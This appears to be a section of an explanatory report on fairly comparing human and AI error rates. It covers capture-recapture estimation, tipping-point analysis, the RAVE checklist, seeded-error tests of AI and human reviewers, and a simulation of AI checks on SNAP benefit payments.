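To estimate the capture and false-report rates, analysts need a *calibration sample*, a set of tasks whose true results they have established separately. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for the sample's uncertainty and a method for dividing the sample between correct and incorrect work. When errors are rare, most of the sample should usually be correct work, because even a low false-report rate has a large effect on the estimate. By Edwards and colleagues' variance formula, the estimate for the people in the example would be most precise with about seven correct tasks for every incorrect one.

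The calibration sample also has to resemble the work being compared. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. Its calibration sample contained no pairs of human reviews, so the estimate for those pairs relied on the untested assumption that error rates were the same for them.

No correction can recover errors from a record that captures none. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate recorded no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The recorded rate, capture rate and false-report rate were all zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is consistent with any true error rate.

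An AI judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate recorded nothing. It did not use the judge's notes or scores, and it failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. Using the judge's output in the gate would probably have raised the capture rate more than improving the judge would.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

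*Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many errors have been missed. Biologists use it to count animals. They mark and release the animals from one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its use in software inspections to 1992.

Suppose two checkers independently examine the same work. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The second checker found 20 of the first checker's 40 errors, or half. If the second checker also found half of all the errors, there must be 60:

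estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The checkers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors between them, so about ten of the estimated 60 remain, and their combined capture rate is about 83%. They have to make their lists before discussing them, because discussion would increase the overlap. They also have to remove false reports before estimating the total, since these would rarely appear on both lists and would make the estimate too high.

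The calculation assumes that one checker finding an error doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it. This fails if some errors are hard for both. Suppose the work contains the 60 errors above and another 40 that neither checker can recognise. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100. The checkers have therefore found half of the errors, not the five sixths that the estimate implies.

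AI checkers can share such blind spots. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems on psychology papers with 100 planted errors. Together the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a reader needed to know.

Running one model twice is an even worse substitute for two independent checkers. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, and the repeats caught no additional errors. The best system caught 71 of the 100 errors. If two runs of a model found the same 71, capture–recapture would estimate a total of 71 and a capture rate of 100%.

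More checkers help, even if they are not perfectly independent. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, tested several versions of the method on software requirements documents with a known number of defects. NASA professionals had each searched the documents alone. The study compared the estimates from every possible combination of inspectors with the known totals.

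The estimates were usually too low. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the best version typically missed the true total by more than 27%. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others were typically off by 5% to 16%. An estimate from only two checkers, as in the example, is therefore better treated as a rough minimum.

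Capture–recapture may also underestimate the number of errors more for people than for AI, or the reverse. If checkers often miss omissions and most human errors are omissions, the method will make people look too good.

### How wrong would the capture rate have to be?

Instead of choosing one capture rate, an analyst can calculate the *tipping point*, the value at which the ranking would reverse. In the example without false reports, the AI has a recorded rate of 1.9% and a capture rate of 95%, so its true rate is 2%. The people's recorded rate is 0.56%. They would also have a true rate of 2% if their capture rate were

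0.56 ÷ 2 = 28%

The people err more often than the AI if the capture rate for their errors is below 28%, and less often if it is above that. The table applies this threshold to the capture rates that federal inspectors found for harm in American hospitals.

| Human capture rate | Estimated human error rate | Compared with the AI's 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 14%, patients discharged in 2008 | 4.0% | People err twice as often |
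| 28%, the tipping point | 2.0% | No difference |
| 35%, low estimate for 2018 | 1.6% | AI errs 1.25 times as often |
| 51%, high estimate for 2018 | 1.1% | AI errs 1.8 times as often |

The two hospital studies therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same recorded rates. An analyst who used only one of their figures could reach a confident conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The random audit of 500 unflagged tasks would be much more useful, because its whole confidence interval, from 9% to 21%, lies below the tipping point. Any errors that the auditors overlooked would lower the capture rate further and strengthen the evidence that people make more errors than the AI.

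The AI's capture rate needs the same treatment. If the people's capture rate is 14%, their true error rate is 4%, and the AI's would be the same if only 47.5% of its errors were recorded. A company that assumed 95% because its software logs everything would need to confirm that staff read enough of the log and recognise enough of the errors in it.

Jang used a similar check when comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, because most companies don't publish their mileage. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. An AI model had sorted the automated cars' crashes into types and might have missed some of this type. If it never put other crashes in this category by mistake, it would have had to miss at least 54% of the real ones for these misses to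 explain the difference under even one definition, and about 77% to explain it under all of them.

Jang also checked the finding without the model, by counting every crash with a left turn or U-turn as one of this type. The automated cars' share was still lower in most comparisons, but it was higher after Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which automated cars drive. The finding is therefore fairly robust to the model's errors, although this check did not confirm it in every case.

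### The RAVE checklist and the evaluation contract

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is the most detailed guide to this kind of comparison in driving. Scanlon and colleagues wrote it after researchers from universities, insurers and car companies met in Washington in January 2024. Its 15 recommendations cover the quality of the method, the openness of the reporting and the interpretation of the results. These recommendations contain 43 items. Of these, 28 are "required" where they apply and the data allow, and 15 are "recommended".

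Studies must, for example, address differences in crash reporting, use the same units on both sides of the comparison, and state whether a person was supervising the car. Adjusting for differences in driving conditions is recommended but not required, although road type and location can change a crash rate considerably.

RAVE also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash against a human benchmark of 750,000, while another drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both fleets go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks, so their improvements look equal, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

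Where bias may remain, RAVE advises researchers to test other assumptions, underestimate the automated car's safety, or both. This advice needs care outside its original purpose. Underestimating safety protects the public from a car that is less safe than it looks, but it could also lead a regulator to reject one that is safer than human drivers. Someone who has to weigh both mistakes needs the best estimate and a range on either side of it.

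The checklist has no item on whether the researchers were independent of the company whose cars they studied. Several of the people who wrote it worked for Waymo or Cruise. Lin and colleagues propose an *evaluation contract*, a written statement of what has to be true before operational data can support a comparison. They identify five ways the data can fail to match a claim. The last column gives hypothetical examples for a company that wants to know whether an AI answers billing emails more accurately than its staff.

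| Mismatch | What the contract has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Which ability the claim concerns, and which outcome represents it | Emails with a wrong amount, not the number of complaints |
| Exposure | The opportunities for error that form the denominator | Emails answered, not customers served |
| Domain | The conditions to which the result applies | Billing questions in English |
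| Capture | How people or systems notice, classify and share errors | The same blinded audit for both sides |
| Governance | Who controls the data, who chooses the comparison and who can check it | The company supplies all emails and an outside auditor draws the sample |

The contract states the claim first and then the data that would support it, rather than starting with the available data and working out what they might prove. Lin and colleagues also want developers to plan the evaluation before deployment, because exposure or missed failures may be impossible to reconstruct later. They would let operators take part, but want outsiders to be able to check the definitions and repeat the analysis.

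Lin and colleagues' proposal is conceptual and comes from a single field. They did not test it on a real comparison or give thresholds for deciding when two sides match well enough. RAVE is more specific but covers only driving. A company comparing people with AI in another field could use the contract to define its question and RAVE as a model for the details.

### A short protocol and what to report

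A company or researcher planning a new comparison could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the decision that depends on the result and the smallest difference in error rates that would change it.
2. Draw tasks from the work in question and give them to both sides, or assign them at random.
3. Define an error and its grades of severity in writing, and try the definition on a few tasks from each side.
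4. Remove signs of who did the work and mix the results.
5. Have at least two assessors, and preferably four or more, search every result separately before they compare findings.
6. Have someone else check a sample of the errors they found and a sample of the work they passed.
7. Calculate both error rates with confidence intervals, and the capture rates at which the ranking would reverse.

Existing standards for AI evaluations cover parts of what the final account should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls for human results with statistical uncertainty, and for any important differences between the human test and the AI's. Under this standard, developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for reporting which prompts, scoring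 rules and access conditions were the same across a comparison. But according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), none of the main reporting guidelines for medical AI applies directly to tests of general-purpose models' abilities.

Any comparison of human and AI error rates should report:

- the claim it is meant to support, who ran and paid for it, and who controlled the data;
- the AI's version and settings, the people's experience, and any help that either side had from the other;
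- how the organisers chose the tasks, how many each side did, and how difficult they were;
- the definition of an error, the smallest error that counted, and the reference standard;
- how assessors looked for errors, and what they knew about who had done the work;
- the errors by type and severity, including those that someone corrected before they did harm;
- each side's capture rate and false-report rate, with the evidence for them, or a plain statement that nobody has measured them;
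- the recorded and corrected error rates, with their uncertainty, as errors per task or other unit of activity;
- the tipping point, and whether realistic capture rates fall on both sides of it.

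## How can human and AI reviewers be compared fairly?

In a fair comparison, people and an AI review the same work, which contains errors the organiser already knows about. The measure is how many of those errors each finds at the same false-alarm rate or the same cost. Several recent studies have measured how many planted errors AI reviewers find, but they did not give people the same task, so they cannot show whether people would have found more.

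Unequal recording is a more serious problem for reviewers than for the people and systems whose work they check. People notice some errors in the original work without looking for them, because a wrong dose may harm a patient or a faulty line of code may crash a program. When a reviewer misses an error, the record shows only that the work passed review. The miss stays hidden unless somebody checks the work again or the error later causes trouble.

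Many mistakes can get through scientific peer review, and counting them takes a second check. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* flagged at least one possible mistake in 2,481 of 2,500 published AI papers, averaging 4.7 per paper. Most of the mistakes were minor, some flags were wrong, and reviewers may have pointed out mistakes that the authors never fixed.

Organisations tend to test an AI reviewer before using it, but the person it would replace has probably never taken such a test. If the AI misses 40% of errors in the test, a manager may reject it in favour of a person who misses 60%, because nobody has measured the person's misses.

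### Errors found, correct flags and false alarms

Three measures describe how well a reviewer finds errors and leaves sound work alone:

share of errors found = errors flagged ÷ all errors

share of flags that are right = errors flagged ÷ all flags

false-alarm rate = sound items flagged ÷ all sound items

Researchers often call the share of errors found *recall* and the share of flags that are correct *precision*. If a reviewer's flags are the only record of errors, recall is the capture rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false-report rate.

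*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) uses "false-positive rate" for the share of a reviewer's flags that are clearly wrong. Many other researchers use it for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that get flagged. The two rates can differ widely, so the shared name can cause confusion. Suppose a reviewer finds half of all errors and flags 2% of sound items. If 50 of 1,000 items contain an error, the reviewer raises 25 correct flags and 19 false ones, so 43% of its flags are wrong.

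The share of a reviewer's flags that are correct also falls when errors are rarer, even if the reviewer is no worse, so this share is a poor way to compare reviewers who checked different work.

### Matching false alarms and cost

Any reviewer can find more errors by flagging more items. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the same team's audit of AI scribes, compares two prompts for an *AI judge*, a model that checks other models' output. The test used 300 clinical texts, 156 of which contained an error that physicians had labelled. One prompt also told the judge to check that nothing important was missing. This longer prompt raised the share of errors found from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised the share of error-free texts flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. When both versions were adjusted so that they flagged 10% of the error-free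 texts, they found the same share of errors, about half. The longer prompt had made the judge flag more texts without making it any better at distinguishing those with errors from those without.

To compare a person and an AI at the same false-alarm rate, the organiser can first measure the person's rate. If the AI gives each item a score, the organiser can then adjust the cutoff score for flagging until the AI's rate matches. People can also rate their confidence in each flag, which lets the organiser compare them with the AI at several false-alarm rates.

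Reviewers also find more errors when they can do more checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts against companies' financial statements, which it could look up one line at a time. It caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each level, but the differences are large. Comparing an AI that had nine lookups with a person who had time for one would mostly measure the difference in how much each could check.

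A fair comparison should count the time people need to check the flags as well as the money spent on the review. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, GPT-5.5 caught the most planted errors and cost about $3 for all ten papers. But it made 512 comments, which would take a person about 43 hours to check at five minutes each. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong, and notes that the systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more.

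Which reviewer looks better may depend on whether they are matched by cost or by false-alarm rate. Cost is probably the better basis if a clerk can dismiss a false alarm in a minute, but the false-alarm rate matters in its own right if each false alarm delays a payment to someone who needs it.

### How to test with seeded errors

A seeded-error test needs work in which the organiser knows where the errors are. The organiser can proceed as follows:

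1. Draw a sample of ordinary work and have experts correct it, so that the sound copies contain as few errors as possible.
2. List the kinds of error that occur in such work, with how common and how serious each is.
3. Plant errors in roughly those proportions in some of the items, and keep a list of them.
4. Have someone else confirm that each planted error is real and that the item still reads naturally.
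5. Mix the seeded items with sound ones and give them to every reviewer, without saying how many errors there are.
6. Compare the flags with the list, using blinded assessors, and check whether any remaining flags point to genuine errors that the experts missed.

The copies meant to be error-free need careful checking because ordinary work already contains errors. Fox and colleagues had AI models audit 98 clinician-written notes from public collections and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the conversation it documented.

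Omissions are particularly hard to plant. The same team made 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note, but only 71 passed its checks. In most of the others, the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally. The omissions that pass such checks may therefore differ from those in ordinary notes.

Seeding began as a way to estimate how many errors remained in a computer program. Suppose testers find 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%, and also find 12 natural ones. If natural errors are as easy to find as seeded ones, the program started with about 20 natural errors, and about eight remain. Like capture–recapture, this method underestimates the total if many natural errors are harder to find.

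People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are simple to define. The AI systems in Litvak's test found the first set so easily that the test could not distinguish between the systems, and Litvak had to make the errors harder to find, partly by deleting text. A planted error may also attract attention because it is odder than a natural one, as when the units suddenly change in a way no professional would change them.

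Older research on spreadsheets shows that unrealistic errors can distort comparisons between people and software. In a 2001 test, the best auditing programs found 80% or more of the seeded errors, about as many as good human inspectors find. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, instead used 97 natural errors that business students had made in 44 spreadsheets. Other students, who each inspected one spreadsheet, found 54 of the errors (56%), which is in the usual range for people looking for seeded errors.

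Five testers also ran two auditing programs on the spreadsheets. The programs usefully flagged an error in five of 970 opportunities (0.52%), even though the testers knew where the errors were and decided doubtful cases in the software's favor. Most of the natural errors came from a wrong plan, such as misunderstanding what to calculate, so there was nothing odd in the cell for the programs to detect. The earlier tests had mostly used the kinds of errors that the software was built to catch.

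The study left out the programs' mapping functions, which display a spreadsheet's structure, so it may understate what the programs can do. In a 2008 study of 50 business spreadsheets, automated tools accounted for about 80% of the errors found. But people inspected only what remained after the tools had run, and nobody knows how many errors both missed.

### What people and AI reviewers have caught

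Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. If physicians did no better in practice, requiring them to approve every draft would still let most such errors through.

AI judges have much more trouble with omissions than with other errors. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of an AI judge score correct clinical notes and copies that each contained one planted error. When the error was an added or altered statement, the judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of comparisons, counting a tie as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' explanation is that a judge can check a false statement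 against the conversation, but an omission leaves no text to check.

The judges did no better when they saw one note at a time, as they would in ordinary use. The version that best separated flawed from correct notes in the paired test flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of correct ones. The researchers then told the model to list the facts in the conversation and look for each one in the note, and it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of correct ones. The costs were similar, at 4.6 cents a note for the new method and 3.6 cents for the earlier one, which asked the model eight times. This is close to a fair comparison, although the researchers set the new method's flagging rule only after the run.

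The new prompt's 36.9% looks slightly better than the physicians' quarter to a third, but Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative. One figure covers omissions from clinical notes, while the other covers several kinds of error in messages. Fox and colleagues also had no human reviewers of their own and give no false-alarm rate for the physicians.

*To Err Is Human* measured the share of errors an AI checker found in research papers and the share of its flags that were right, but on different samples. The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60.0% of them, averaged over three runs. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%). The researchers also reviewed its 316 flags in 60 published papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

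These two figures do not show how many sound passages the checker flags, so they can't be compared with a human reviewer's false-alarm rate. The 60 papers also came only from those in which the checker had flagged a potentially substantive mistake. If both figures held for all 2,500 papers, the average of 4.7 flags per paper would imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper. That estimate would be too low if natural mistakes were harder to find than the planted ones.

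Zubeldia and colleagues avoided the problem of different samples by using planted errors and clean copies of the same papers. In 15 astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 with a short list of what to check found 68.9% of the errors, and the researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6%. On the clean copies, 17.1% of GPT-5.5's flags were clearly wrong, compared with 2.8% of Skepthical's. Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper, several times as much as a typical single-model review. Whether Skepthical is worth the extra money depends on how much it costs to deal with a wrong flag.

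### A worked comparison

Suppose a person and an AI separately review the same 1,000 items, 50 of which contain one seeded error each. The numbers are illustrative, though the person's 40% catch rate is close to the 41% of errors that managers caught in the experiment with AI and human labels. The combined reviewer flags an item if either the person or the AI does. The person and the AI raise false alarms on different items.

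| Reviewer | Errors found, of 50 | Sound items flagged, of 950 | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 20 | 19 | 2% | 51% |
| AI, original setting | 35 | 95 | 10% | 27% |
| AI, set to match the person | 25 | 19 | 2% | 57% |
| Person and matched AI, unrelated misses | 35 | 38 | 4% | 48% |
| Person and matched AI, shared blind spots | 30 | 38 | 4% | 44% |
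| AI alone, set to 4% | 30 | 38 | 4% | 44% |

At its original setting, the AI finds 75% more errors than the person but raises five times as many false alarms. At the person's false-alarm rate, it finds only 25% more. But even with the extra false alarms, the original setting would take less human time. If the person spends three minutes on each item, the review takes 50 hours, while checking all 130 of the AI's flags at five minutes each would take about 11. Even if the checker wrongly dismissed a fifth of the real errors among those flags, 28 would remain, eight more than the person found.

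A test with 50 seeded errors is too small to establish the difference between the person and the AI at matched false-alarm rates. If their misses are unrelated, the person finds ten errors that the AI misses, and the AI finds 15 that the person misses. With 25 errors found by only one reviewer, two equally good reviewers would differ by at least five about 42% of the time. If the true detection rates are 40% and 50%, the test would need about 390 seeded errors for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

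### When a second reviewer adds little

The benefit of combining reviewers depends on whether one finds what the other misses. In the example, the matched AI misses 25 errors. If the person is as likely to find these as any others, they find 40% of them, or ten, and the total rises from 25 to 35. If the same errors are hard for both, the person may find only five, for a total of 30. The organiser could also reach 30 by using the AI alone at a 4% false-alarm rate, which would save the person's 50 hours.

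The person also has to review the items before seeing the AI's flags. Otherwise automation bias could lead them to pass whatever the AI passed, and the two reviewers' misses would overlap even more.

Reviewers that work differently seem less likely to miss the same errors. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical had to retrieve and read the cited papers, while the coding agent Claude Code could have done so but never did. Skepthical found 46.7% of the planted citation errors and Claude Code found 26.7%. Zubeldia and colleagues found almost no correlation between which errors the two caught, so together they would have found about 60%.

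People might complement AI judges by catching omissions, since the physicians were no worse at finding omissions than other errors. But none of these studies measured how much the errors people miss overlap with the errors AI misses. An organisation needs to know this before it pays for both kinds of review.

A simulation of food benefits in the United States shows how much can depend on such overlap. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of these benefits if errors affect 6% or more of the money paid. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared three ways to check cases before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search the riskiest for errors. In the second, an AI reads every file and staff check only the discrepancies it flags. The third combines the two, with staff checking the flags first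 and then searching cases that have none.

The simulation used real records of payment errors but assumed how well the AI and staff would find them. It gave the AI an 80% chance of flagging an error visible in the file and no chance of flagging most others, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. Staff had an 80% chance of correcting a flagged error in five minutes. Without a flag, they needed ten minutes to search one part of a case, with a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

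Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, AI flags alone brought 19 below it, risk-based searches brought 25 and the combined method brought 26. Where both the risk-based and combined methods succeeded, the risk-based method typically took about seven times as much staff time. Much of that difference follows from the assumption that checking a flag is faster and more reliable than searching without one. Errors the AI could not detect made a large difference in some states. AI flags quickly brought California below the threshold, but in Massachusetts the detectable errors ran out before the state got there.

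The combined method fills this gap because the simulation assumes that staff have a 50% chance of finding undisclosed wages, the same as for a typing mistake. In practice, staff reading the same file may be little more likely than the AI to notice a job that the file doesn't mention. Chohlas-Wood tested higher success rates for these searches but not lower ones. If staff also miss these jobs, the combined method would correct fewer errors than in the simulation, and a state that relied on it could still miss the 6% target.
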